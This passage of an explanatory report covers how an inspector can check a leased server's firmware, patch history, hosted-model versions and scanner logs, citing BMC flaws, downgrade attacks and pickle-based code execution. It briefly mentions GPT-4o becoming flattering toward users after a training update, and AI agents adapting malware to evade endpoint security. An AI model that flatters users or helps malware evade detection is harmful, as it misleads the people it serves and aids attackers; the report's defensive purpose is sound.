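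A failed replay doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the server. In *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, the security blogger mjg59 (2023) describes a machine whose log would not replay for register 7, so it couldn't be used to tell whether secure boot had been on. A mismatch shows that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one. mjg59 attached a logic analyser, a device that records electrical signals, to the main board and captured what the TPM received during start-up. The processor had sent one measurement before the firmware started, and the firmware had then miscalculated that measurement when writing the log. The log replayed correctly once mjg59 had replaced the wrong value.

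The opposite error is more dangerous. A TPM records the measurements it receives but cannot check whether they are true. For example, Microsoft's TPM Replay is a firmware feature that lets developers send the TPM any sequence of measurements to test how an operating system responds. Malicious UEFI firmware could do the same and send the measurements of a clean server.

The defence is to have something that runs before the UEFI measure it. On many Intel machines, a feature called Boot Guard makes the processor the root of trust by having it check and measure the firmware before running it. mjg59 explains that the processor sends this measurement to the TPM through a privileged channel that firmware can't use, so the register starts from a different value. Firmware on a machine without Boot Guard therefore can't fake the measurement.

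### How the other devices prove their firmware

The TPM's log covers what the main processors run during start-up. It doesn't normally cover the BMC, which is already running by then, and it records little about the firmware inside a GPU or a network card. Many of these devices now produce their own evidence about their firmware.

One method is the *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. It is meant for devices without a TPM. The manufacturer puts a random secret in each chip, and the chip does the following every time it starts:

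1. Code fixed in the chip reads the secret and hashes the first piece of firmware.
2. It combines the two into a new value. One formula that Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives is H(secret || H(firmware)).
3. It blocks all access to the original secret until the next restart.
4. It starts the firmware and hands over only the new value.

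Each piece of firmware can repeat the procedure for the next one, using the value it received in place of the original secret. Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how each piece also derives a key pair and signs a certificate containing the next piece's measurement. If malware replaces the first piece of firmware, the chip derives a different value, which leads to different keys, so the malware can't sign as the genuine firmware.

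DICE has limits that follow from its design. It doesn't measure the code that takes the measurements, and in some chips the manufacturer can update that code, so the inspector has to trust the update process. Anyone who extracts the derived value from genuine firmware can impersonate the device. An attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running may also get the keys.

The *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM) defines a common set of messages that one device can use to request another's certificates and signed measurements. DMTF, the industry group behind it, has added support for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF's *SPDM Specification* leaves policy decisions, such as which firmware is acceptable, to whoever uses it.

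The switch units in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which connect large groups of GPUs, combine several of these methods. Separate root-of-trust chips measure the firmware of the BMC, the UEFI and the switches, while a TPM covers the programs that load the operating system. The BMC collects the signed measurements from the other chips and passes them to the inspector. A malicious BMC could withhold these measurements but couldn't forge them, because it doesn't have the signing keys. But it might be able to replay old ones. One of the interfaces lets the inspector leave out the nonce, the random number that shows the evidence is fresh, and the BMC then generates one itself. An inspector who doesn't trust the BMC should therefore always supply a nonce.

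NVIDIA's check of a GPU's "driver" measurements does not directly cover the driver that runs in the operating system. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its start-up firmware, its fuses (tiny one-way switches that fix some of its settings) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. So even if the GPU's report matches NVIDIA's published "driver" values, the clinic group still has to hash the driver itself.

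Hardware that nobody has tampered with can also fail this check. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty section of memory and carry on working. This changes their measurements, and NVIDIA warns that some older drivers report the change as a mismatch.

### Four ways to inspect

An inspector can look at firmware in four main ways, and the more reliable ones take more work.

| Method | Effort | What can deceive it |
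|---|---|---|
| Ask the operating system for version numbers | Minutes, remotely | A compromised operating system, or firmware that gives it false answers |
| Ask the BMC for version numbers | Minutes, with a BMC password | A compromised BMC |
| Read signed measurements and compare them with reference values | Some hours to set up, then minutes for each server | A dishonest or faulty root of trust, stolen signing keys, or a change after the measurement |
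| Read the flash chip with external equipment and compare the image | Hours for each server, switched off and open | Firmware stored on a chip that nobody read, or altered hardware |

Asking the operating system or the BMC for firmware versions is fine for finding servers that someone forgot to update. On a recent Lenovo GPU server, a single command to the BMC returns the firmware versions of its components, according to Lenovo. But the reply can be false, as the iLOBleed malware showed by faking updates. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, the new version number on the old version's login screen gave the malware away. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* expected its makers to correct that mistake soon.

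Signed measurements are much better evidence because the software under inspection doesn't hold the key. But they are only as reliable as the reference values they are compared with. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs, network cards and switches, as the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes. Some components in a typical server, such as older power supplies, have no signed measurements.

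The most direct method is to switch the server off, connect a reader to the flash chip and copy its contents to a separate, clean computer. Malware in the firmware can't interfere because it isn't running. The inspector then compares the copy with the manufacturer's image, leaving out areas that hold settings, logs or serial numbers, which differ even between uncompromised servers. Those areas need a separate check, since an attacker can do damage by changing a setting.

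Inspectors can't always compare a firmware's hash with a known good one. According to Critical Insight, HPE gave owners no normal way to read iLO firmware. Some manufacturers publish only encrypted images, or none. For such cases, Eclypsium sells comparisons against its own database of more than 30 million known good device programs, but the inspector then has to trust that database.

A flash image also shows only the firmware that is stored, which may differ from the firmware that was running. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains that new firmware takes effect only after a restart, and for some components only after someone cuts the mains power. If an administrator installed an update but never restarted the server, the chip would hold the new version while the server still ran the old one.

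The clinic group can't open a server it leases. It could ask the hosting company to let it collect signed measurements with its own nonce, and to read the BMC's flash chip before handing over the machine. Reading the chip would take the company some work, and many companies would probably refuse to do it for a single server.

### Protect, detect and recover

In May 2018, NIST published the final version of SP 800-193, its firmware guidelines, which Regenscheid drafted. The guidelines cover every device in the server that has firmware, and they recommend that manufacturers provide three capabilities. *Protection* means keeping unauthorised changes out, mainly by checking the signature on every update. *Detection* means noticing when firmware or important settings have changed. *Recovery* means restoring them to a good state.

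AMI, a firmware maker, describes the resulting grades. A server is "protected" if its critical devices meet the requirements for protection, and "recoverable" if they can detect and repair corruption. It is "resilient" only if they do all of this. A buyer should ask which devices such a claim covers, since a server with a resilient UEFI may still have a network card that accepts unsigned firmware.

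The guidelines are written for manufacturers, and an inspector can't rely on a manufacturer's claim of compliance as proof that the mechanisms work. Supermicro's BMCs show how protection can fail even when the manufacturer checks signatures and responds to reports.

### The Supermicro flaws

In January 2025 Supermicro, a large maker of GPU and other servers, announced a patch for CVE-2024-10237. NVIDIA's researchers had found this flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs check firmware updates. The BMC verified a signature, but it used a table inside the uploaded file to determine which parts the signature covered. A carefully altered file could therefore pass the check with malicious code in it.

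Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reports that the security company Binarly found a way around the patch (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). An attacker needs administrative access to the BMC to exploit either flaw, but can then install firmware that survives restarts and gives lasting control of the BMC and, through it, the server's operating system.

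CVE-2025-6198 is the more troubling of the two for an inspector because it defeated a root-of-trust feature. Supermicro promised this protection in its documentation for the board that Binarly tested, but at start-up the feature checked only the BMC's boot loader. Binarly altered the kernel of the BMC's operating system, and it still ran. Ivanov also found that the board accepted older firmware versions, which makes downgrades possible.

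The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaws scored 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, which counts as medium severity. The scores are presumably not higher because exploiting the flaws requires administrative access. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) records no known exploitation of CVE-2025-6198 but rates its technical impact as "total". Administrative access may be easier to get than it sounds. Moore writes that on some makes of BMC, anyone with full control of the server's operating system can give commands to the BMC as an administrator without a password. A company that leases out whole servers gives every tenant that control.

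*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly also bypassed the patches for these two flaws, which led to CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. Supermicro released new patches in January 2026, a year after the first. Binarly reviewed the code for the two boards it had studied and concluded that the problem was fixed.

Ivanov still had two reservations. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so old, vulnerable firmware still has a valid signature and only other checks keep it out. Also, on one board, Supermicro had put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that did the checking before. An attacker with full control of that operating system might be able to bypass the check.

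NVIDIA's analysis suggests that the trouble extends beyond one manufacturer. Its researchers studied AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use, found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let them run their own code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also lacked several protections that have been standard elsewhere for years. In another test, they used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to get into the server's operating system without a password. AMI has since patched the flaws.

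### What changed for defenders

Owners of affected Supermicro servers now need the patches from January 2026 or later. For the two boards that Binarly examined, these are BMC version 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F. A server with the patches from early 2025 could have looked up to date at the time and still been vulnerable to a variant of the same attack.

Installing the patch fixes the vulnerability but may not remove an attacker who has already exploited it, because malicious firmware can fake an update, as iLOBleed did. If an earlier intrusion is suspected, someone should read the flash chip with external equipment and, if necessary, rewrite it the same way. Such an intrusion is now plausible, since in June 2025 CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw on that list.

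NVIDIA and InfoQ both advise keeping BMCs on a separate management network and off the public internet, but Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 BMCs reachable from the internet. It also found 24,129 devices with a weakness, which researchers described in 2013, that would let a stranger obtain data for guessing a password offline. Setting a password on the UEFI settings also helps, since without one an intruder on the BMC can open the settings screen and turn secure boot off. However, a password would not have stopped NVIDIA's researchers from writing to the flash chip directly.

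The clinic group can do little of this itself, but it can ask the hosting company which board and BMC version its server has, who can reach the BMC over the network, and what the company does to the BMC between tenants. If the company only reinstalls the operating system, nobody has checked the BMC.

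## Reading the patch history

A patch history records which software versions a machine has had and when each one changed. The clinic group would need it to find out, for example, whether the hosting company has installed the January 2026 BMC patches.

The patch history is spread across several records. On a Linux server, the *package database* lists the installed programs and their versions, and update logs give the date of every installation, upgrade and removal. The BMC usually keeps a log of firmware updates, and the GPU driver reports its version number. The serving software may not appear in the package database, because engineers often install it as a *container*, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. For containers and models, the inspector has to check deployment records, which show who put which version on which server. Release notes explain what the developer changed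 between versions, although they rarely mention everything.

It helps that different people keep these records. An intruder on the server can edit its update log, but probably not the clinic group's list of approved changes or the hosting company's maintenance records.

### Rebuilding the sequence

Suppose the clinic group's records contain these entries for the six months since approval:

| Date | Record | Entry |
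|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Approval manifest | Serving software 2.3, GPU driver 61, kernel 12 |
| 10 March | Update log | GPU driver 61 replaced by 62 |
| 14 April | Deployment record | Serving software 2.3 replaced by 2.4 |
| 27 May | Deployment record | Serving software 2.2 replaced by 2.5 |
| 3 July | Update log | Kernel 12 replaced by 13 |

An inspector can read them as follows:

1. Put all the entries on one timeline, converting the times to a single time zone.
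2. Check that each entry starts from the version where the previous one ended. The serving software should have been at 2.4 on 27 May, but the entry gives 2.2. Somebody must have gone back two releases after 14 April without recording it.
3. Look for gaps. If the operating system normally installs security updates every week, a month without any means that the updates failed, someone switched them off, or entries are missing.
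4. Look for versions that go backwards. The inspector has to compare version numbers part by part, because 2.10 is later than 2.9 even though a program that sorts them as text would put it first.
5. Match every entry to an approved change, and every approved change to an entry. An approved patch with no entry may never have reached the server.
6. Compare the latest version in the records with the files on disk.
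7. Compare the files on disk with the code in memory.

A gap or a backward step in the patch history can come from routine maintenance rather than an attack. Engineers often return to an older release when a new one has problems, and they may forget to record the change. Debian also deletes its update logs after about a year by default. But the clinic group never approved version 2.2 for use after February, so the group still needs an explanation and can't assume that the summaries from those weeks came from the system it tested.

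### Checking the disk and the memory

A version number doesn't prove which files are installed, so the inspector should hash them and compare the results with the supplier's signed package for that version. Linux tools can also compare installed files with hashes in the package database, but a match there is weaker evidence because the database is on the server under inspection.

Software with an old version number can still contain recent security fixes. Debian and Red Hat often add these fixes to an older release instead of moving their users to a new one, and they change only the last part of the version number. An inspector who looks only at the main number will report flaws that the supplier has already fixed.

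Software, like firmware, can be up to date in storage while an older version is still running. A program keeps using the code it loaded at startup until somebody restarts it, and a new kernel normally has to wait for a restart of the whole server. The entry for 3 July could therefore be accurate while the server still runs kernel 12. NVIDIA's Linux driver sometimes makes this visible, because part of it runs in the kernel and part is in ordinary files. If an update replaces the files and nobody restarts the driver, NVIDIA's status tool stops with an error about mismatched versions.

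A server can also have a fix that neither its kernel file nor its version number shows, because *live patching* changes the kernel in memory without a restart.

The easiest test is to compare the time a program started with the time its files last changed. A program that started before the update is still running the old version. Linux can also list programs that are using files an update has since deleted. Hashing the code in memory is harder because the system adjusts some addresses as the code loads, so even an unaltered copy may not match the file. All of these tests rely on the operating system to provide accurate information.

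### How the records can mislead

Copying a file into place without the package tool leaves no entry in the update log. Entries can also be accurate but ambiguous. A deployment record may identify a container by a tag such as "stable", which its publisher can move to a different bundle at any time, so two entries with the same tag may refer to different software.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how Git, which most programmers use to keep the history of their code, names versions of that code. A branch name moves whenever someone adds new work. A tag marks a fixed point, such as a release, but people can still move or delete it. The name of a commit, a single saved version, is a hash of its content, so it can't later refer to a different version. The clinic group's deployment records should therefore include each container's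 hash as well as its tag.

A complete and accurate patch history can also mislead if a patch didn't work, as with Supermicro's first fixes. The most troubling case for an inspector, though, is a machine that has reverted to an older version but reports that it is up to date.

### Windows Downdate

The BlackLotus malware, which appeared in 2023, used a downgrade attack, replacing the program that starts Windows with an older, vulnerable version. That case led Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, to look for similar weaknesses elsewhere in Windows. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) reports that Leviev took over the Windows Update process and used it to install old versions of critical parts of the operating system.

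Leviev presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the tool bypassed all the update system's verification steps, including its integrity checks, and the downgraded system then falsely reported that it was fully updated. The old files were genuine Microsoft releases, so checking their signatures would not have exposed them, but comparing their hashes with those of the current release would have, provided that the inspector used a clean machine.

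The attack requires administrator rights on the computer. SC Media describes these as easy to get, because Windows makes its first user an administrator by default. They should be harder to get on a well-run server, where few people have them, but an intruder who does get them can use a downgrade to bring back flaws that the owner believes are patched.

Leviev had told Microsoft about the problem in February 2024, but Microsoft had no fix ready by the time of the talk. It then offered administrators an optional block list of old system files, but using the list can stop a computer from starting with outdated recovery disks.

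In October, SafeBreach (2024) described how Leviev had undone a single patch on a fully updated Windows 11 machine, which reopened a way around the rule that Windows loads only signed drivers into its kernel. Microsoft had fixed one of the original flaws, but the takeover of the update process didn't qualify for a fix because, under Microsoft's policy, an administrator who gains control of the kernel has not crossed a "security boundary". Leviev argued that organisations should watch for downgrades anyway. That seems right for an inspector, who needs to know that a version has changed even if the supplier doesn't class the method as a vulnerability.

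### Version numbers that only go up

One defence against downgrades is a *security version number*, separate from the ordinary version number. The manufacturer raises the security version number only when a release fixes a flaw serious enough that earlier releases should no longer run. The device stores a minimum, m, and starts a release with security version s only if s ≥ m. Once the new release is working, the device raises m to s.

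Suppose firmware releases 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 have security versions 3, 3 and 4. After a device has moved to 5.2 and raised its minimum security version to 4, it rejects 5.0 and 5.1, although both still have valid signatures. If release 5.3 also has security version 4, the owner can go back from 5.3 to 5.2.

This works only if an attacker can't lower the minimum. In ordinary flash memory, someone could restore an old minimum along with the old firmware. Some chips therefore record the minimum in fuses and blow one more fuse for each increase. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose can raise its minimum at most 32 times. Other chips, including TPMs, have counters that software can increase but never decrease.

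Manufacturers are sometimes slow to raise the minimum, because customers then can't return to an older release if the new one is faulty. Until they do, the downgrade still works. The counter also doesn't prevent a change between releases with the same security version. If the clinic group approved 5.1 and someone installed 5.0, the device would accept it, so the group still has to compare the exact version or hash.

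The checker can set its own minimum security version. A hospital could refuse to send records to any server whose signed evidence shows a version below 4, and it could raise that minimum as soon as a new flaw becomes public. The old firmware could still run, but it wouldn't receive the hospital's records. The version number has to come from an earlier layer, because an attacker could exploit the known flaw to make the old firmware report a newer version.

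### Hosted models

A customer who uses a model on its developer's servers has no package database to read. The customer sends requests to a name, and the provider decides what runs behind it. Some names are *aliases*, such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer version. Others are *pinned*, usually with a date in the name, and are meant for customers who don't want the model to change.

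In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis also cite reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

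Ristea and Mavroudis define the missing property precisely. A name i leads to a configuration r(i; c) on each occasion c when someone uses it. The name is *stable* over a context C, such as a two-month period or a group of customers, if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A safety claim is *bound* if the name it relies on is stable wherever people intend to use the claim. An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but nobody can later establish which system that was.

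They tested the most detailed version label they could find, a field called system_fingerprint that OpenAI returned with each answer. OpenAI described it as identifying the configuration that had handled the request. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent requests to six model names in batches of 100, about two batches a day for each name. They used one account in the United States, and kept the prompt, the random seed and all other settings the same. Any variation in the fingerprint therefore had to come from OpenAI's side. The survey collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name:

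| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (pinned) | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 (pinned) | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (pinned) | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 (pinned) | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

Fingerprints changed under pinned names too. Even for the steadiest name, two answers picked at random from the two months would have the same fingerprint less than 19% of the time, because the chance of a match can't exceed the share of answers with the most common fingerprint. A customer who treated every new fingerprint as a warning would get warnings constantly.

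Some fingerprints appeared under two names, but only when one name was an alias for the other, so the field at least distinguished the different models in the survey. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 with the April 2025 snapshot. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the aliases pointed to those snapshots.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to support a safety claim. The numbers show that a customer can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a system is unchanged, but not that OpenAI altered the weights behind a pinned name. OpenAI has never published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new value might reflect only a different chip or a small update to the serving code. The definition of instability requires "materially different" configurations, and counting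 fingerprint values can't establish whether the differences are material. The study did not measure whether the answers changed.

OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer API leaves it out. Customers can still request a pinned model name and record it with the date of every answer, which would help them reconstruct an incident later. To check that the provider actually ran the model it named, they would need signed evidence from its servers or statistical tests on the answers.

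### A regime that makes version records compulsory

Carmakers have to keep much better records than AI providers do. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), which took effect in January 2021, sets rules for software updates in cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. The rules are part of *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. An update can change an approved vehicle years after its sale, so the authority needs a way to link the vehicle's software to the approval.

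The regulation does this with an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the UN regulation that covers the function. For example, the identifier for driver assistance under Regulation No. 171 is the R171SWIN. The identifier represents all the software that affects the approved characteristics. An inspector must be able to read it through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. A manufacturer that doesn't store the identifier in the vehicle must declare the software versions to the authority, and those versions must be readable through the same port.

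For each identifier, the manufacturer has to keep an auditable register of the relevant software before and after every update, with version numbers and "integrity validation data", such as hashes. It also has to record:

- the purpose of each update and which vehicles it is for
- which approved systems the update may affect, and whether the manufacturer sought a new approval
- confirmation that the update passed its tests

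The regulation counts changes to configuration parameters as software updates, so a manufacturer can't leave them out as routine adjustments. The manufacturer must also have a process for verifying that the software versions in a vehicle's components match the identifier. The authority certifies these processes for up to three years at a time and tests a sample vehicle to see whether the manufacturer follows them.

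The rules applied to all new types of car, lorry and trailer in the EU from July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Great Britain made them compulsory for new vehicle types from June 2026, according to the agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

These requirements apply whether or not the software uses AI. The regulation defines software as "digital data and instruction", which presumably includes the weights of a neural network that helps steer a car. Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and brake while a human driver supervises. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires both an R171SWIN and compliance with No. 156. A manufacturer that retrains the network behind such a system and sends the new weights to its cars would therefore have to record the update and assess whether the approval is still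 valid.

More such rules may follow. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal from May 2026 to add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. UN News (2026) reports that in June the UN adopted its first general rules for self-driving vehicles, which require audited safety management systems. These rules rely heavily on monitoring vehicles in use, and the results will be hard to interpret unless the manufacturer knows which software each vehicle was running at the time.

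Under Regulation No. 156, the identifier has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same identifier may run different software. The hashes that would distinguish them are in the manufacturer's register, which the authorities can ask to see but an ordinary owner can't. The car itself also supplies the identifier that an inspector reads at the diagnostic port. The manufacturer must protect this identifier against unauthorised changes, but can choose the method and disclose it to the authority in confidence.

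## Reading scanner logs

Patch histories and deployment records cover the software that people meant to install. Most organisations look for software that nobody meant to install by running scanners, which search a machine for signs of threats and write the results to a log. Suppose the hosting company sends the clinic group six months of weekly log entries, and every entry ends with "0 threats found". These logs could be fairly good evidence or almost none, depending on the kind of scanner, what it examined and how often it misses threats.

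### What a clean entry means

*Malware scanners* compare files with malware signatures, which are patterns found in known malicious programs and are unrelated to digital signatures. *Endpoint detection* tools also watch running programs for suspicious behaviour, such as reading stored passwords.

*Vulnerability scanners* look for known flaws, not intruders. If they have a login, they can read the list of installed packages. Otherwise, they can only send requests over the network and infer flaws from the replies.

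*File-integrity monitors* hash a chosen set of files and compare the results with earlier hashes. *Model-file scanners* search models for code that would run when somebody loads them.

| Scanner | What a clean entry means | Something it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner or endpoint detection tool | Nothing matched a known pattern of malware or suspicious behaviour | New malware written to avoid those patterns |
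| Vulnerability scanner without a login | No service visible from the network appeared to have a known flaw | An outdated GPU driver |
| Vulnerability scanner with a login | No version it could identify was on its list of flawed versions | An intruder on a fully patched server |
| File-integrity monitor | No file on its list had changed | A change in memory, or to a file not on the list |
| Model-file scanner | Nothing in the file matched its rules for dangerous code | Weights altered to give different answers |

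None of these normally reads the firmware in a BMC, so a clean log has little bearing on implants there.

One kind of scanner can't substitute for another. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded seven malicious model files to Hugging Face, with the platform's permission, for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. ClamAV, which Hugging Face runs on every file, reported no issue with any of them. ClamAV is a general malware scanner and the attacks were specific to model files, so it hadn't malfunctioned. Cisco has since announced that it will scan every public file on the platform with an updated ClamAV engine.

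### Why some model files can run code

A *pickle* is a file in Python's own format for saving objects. It is also the traditional format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which the computer carries out in order as it loads the file. One kind of instruction fetches a function by name from the Python software on the machine, and another calls that function with values from the file.

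Harmless models need these instructions to rebuild their parts. But an attacker can publish a file that also names a function that runs operating system commands. The commands run as soon as somebody loads the model, with that person's permissions.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, has no such instructions. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), a safetensors file contains the size of its header, then the header, which lists the name and number type of each tensor (a block of weights), and then the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also refuses a file with leftover bytes, so nobody can append a program to the end. GGUF loaders ignore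 leftover bytes.

Pickles are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. PyTorch now restricts pickles to a short list of functions by default, but some harmless models won't load unless the user turns the restriction off.

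If the clinic group's 30 weight files are in safetensors format, they can't run code by themselves, but other files in the same download might. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a credential-stealing repository that contained no weights at all. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face gave no warning about it, but that same day disabled all 13 repositories involved.

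### How to read the log

An inspector should get answers to these questions before giving any weight to "0 threats found":

1. **What did the scanner examine?** The log should give the number of files, and preferably their names, to compare with the manifest.
2. **With what privileges did it run?** A scanner without administrator rights can't read every file. A vulnerability scanner whose login failed may carry on from the outside and produce a much shorter list of problems.
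3. **How old were its rules?** A scanner can't recognise a pattern that its makers added later. The version of the scanner matters as well, because scanners have flaws of their own.
4. **Did the scan finish?** It may have crashed, run out of time or skipped files it couldn't open.
5. **Which exclusions did someone set?** Administrators often exclude model folders because scanning 140 GB is slow. Many malware scanners also skip very large files, and each of the clinic group's weight files is nearly 5 GB.
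6. **Where was the log stored?** A copy that another machine received at the time is better than one on the server, especially if someone sealed it against later changes.
7. **Are there silent periods?** A missing week may mean that the server was off, that the scanner failed or that somebody stopped it. Malware can cause the failure itself: *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) describes attacks that overload such tools with data.

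A scanner log can report no infected files because the scanner failed to scan any. A flaw in PickleScan, the best-known scanner for pickles, had this effect in versions before 1.0.3, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-53875*. OSV's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) prints the log from a scan of a malicious file. It begins with an error message and ends with a summary that includes "Scanned files: 0" and "Infected files: 0". Someone who searched the logs only for infected files would count this as a clean result.

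Unfinished scans can be very common. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three model-file scanners on 145 groups of artificial test files. One scanner, ModelScan, finished only 67 groups. It was right about every group for which it finished and gave a definite answer, which would look like perfect accuracy in a summary, but it failed to finish 48 of the 70 malicious groups.

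Labels on a website can hide the same problem. Two of the files that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded were in Skops, a format that none of Hugging Face's scanners supported. One scanner returned "not a pickle", another "not a model", and the remaining two "no issue". Hugging Face combined these results into the label "Safe". In the same study, 39 of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a platform that had scanners. A missing label can mean that the file is waiting to be scanned, that the scan is under way or that it failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

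JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. That seems right, because an attacker may have caused the failure on purpose.

### What a clean result is worth

Even a complete scan with current rules can miss a compromise. Suppose that intruders control 2% of servers like the clinic group's, that the scanner catches 60% of those compromises, and that it wrongly flags 5% of sound servers. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. Among 10,000 such servers, the results would be:

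| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,390 servers with a clean result, 80 are compromised, so a clean result only a little more than halves the probability of compromise, from 2% to about 0.85%. Of the 610 servers with an alarm, 120 are compromised, so an alarm raises the probability to about 20%, and about four in five alarms are false.

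In general, if p is the probability before the scan, s the share of compromises that the scanner catches and f the share of sound servers that it wrongly flags, then

P(compromised, given a clean result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When s equals f, the terms (1 − s) and (1 − f) cancel, and the probability stays at p. This happens with an implant below the scanner's reach, such as one in the BMC. The scanner flags 5% of the servers that have the implant, just as it flags 5% of sound ones. That leaves 190 compromised servers among 9,500 clean results, which is still 2%.

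The clinic group can't treat its 26 weekly results as independent evidence. A scanner that missed a program in February will probably miss it in March for the same reason, unless its rules have changed. Treating the results as independent would wrongly put the probability of a compromise below one in a hundred billion.

*Mutate to Bypass* (2026) gives some idea of how much a month of new rules can help. The study used a team of AI agents to adapt malware to evade endpoint tools, and tested each tool 90 times. Windows Defender missed the malware in 87.8% of tests at first and 76.7% a month later, while Elastic Security missed it in 20.0% and then 18.9%. The rates for ordinary malware should be much lower, because these samples were built to evade detection. If the clinic group faced only intruders this careful, and Windows Defender also flagged 5% of sound servers, a clean result would lower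 the probability that a server is compromised from 2% to only about 1.85%, or to 1.6% with rules a month newer.

### Adding a second scanner

Suppose the clinic group runs a second scanner with the same error rates. If the two scanners' errors are independent, the second detects 60% of the 80 compromises the first missed. That leaves 32 compromised servers among the roughly 8,877 with two clean results, or 0.36%.

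If the second scanner has the same blind spot, it flags those 80 servers no more often than sound ones. About 76 of them get a second clean result, along with 8,845 sound servers, so the probability that a server with two clean results is not sound is still 0.85%. The second clean log would give the clinic group no additional reason for confidence.

Different model-file scanners can miss the same malicious file. In August 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) listed a flaw that let a malicious pickle past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. According to Qin and colleagues, the main pickle scanners all assess a file largely by the names of the functions it imports. An attacker who finds a dangerous function that one scanner misses therefore has a good chance of getting past another.

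Even scanners that work differently can miss the same file. ModelScan reads a pickle without running it, whereas ModelTracer runs it and monitors its behavior. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test file that got past both by writing to a location the attacker chose. ModelScan's list of unsafe functions didn't include the ones the file used, and ModelTracer didn't classify writing to files as malicious.

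Frequent disagreement between scanners isn't necessarily a good sign either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners of agent skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Of the 35,600 entries that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% triggered only one and 1.3% triggered all three. The scanners were partly looking for different problems, so using all three covers more kinds of problem but also brings three sets of false alarms to deal with. For the clinic group, a file-integrity monitor would probably add more to a malware scanner than a second malware scanner would.

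### How often model-file scanners miss

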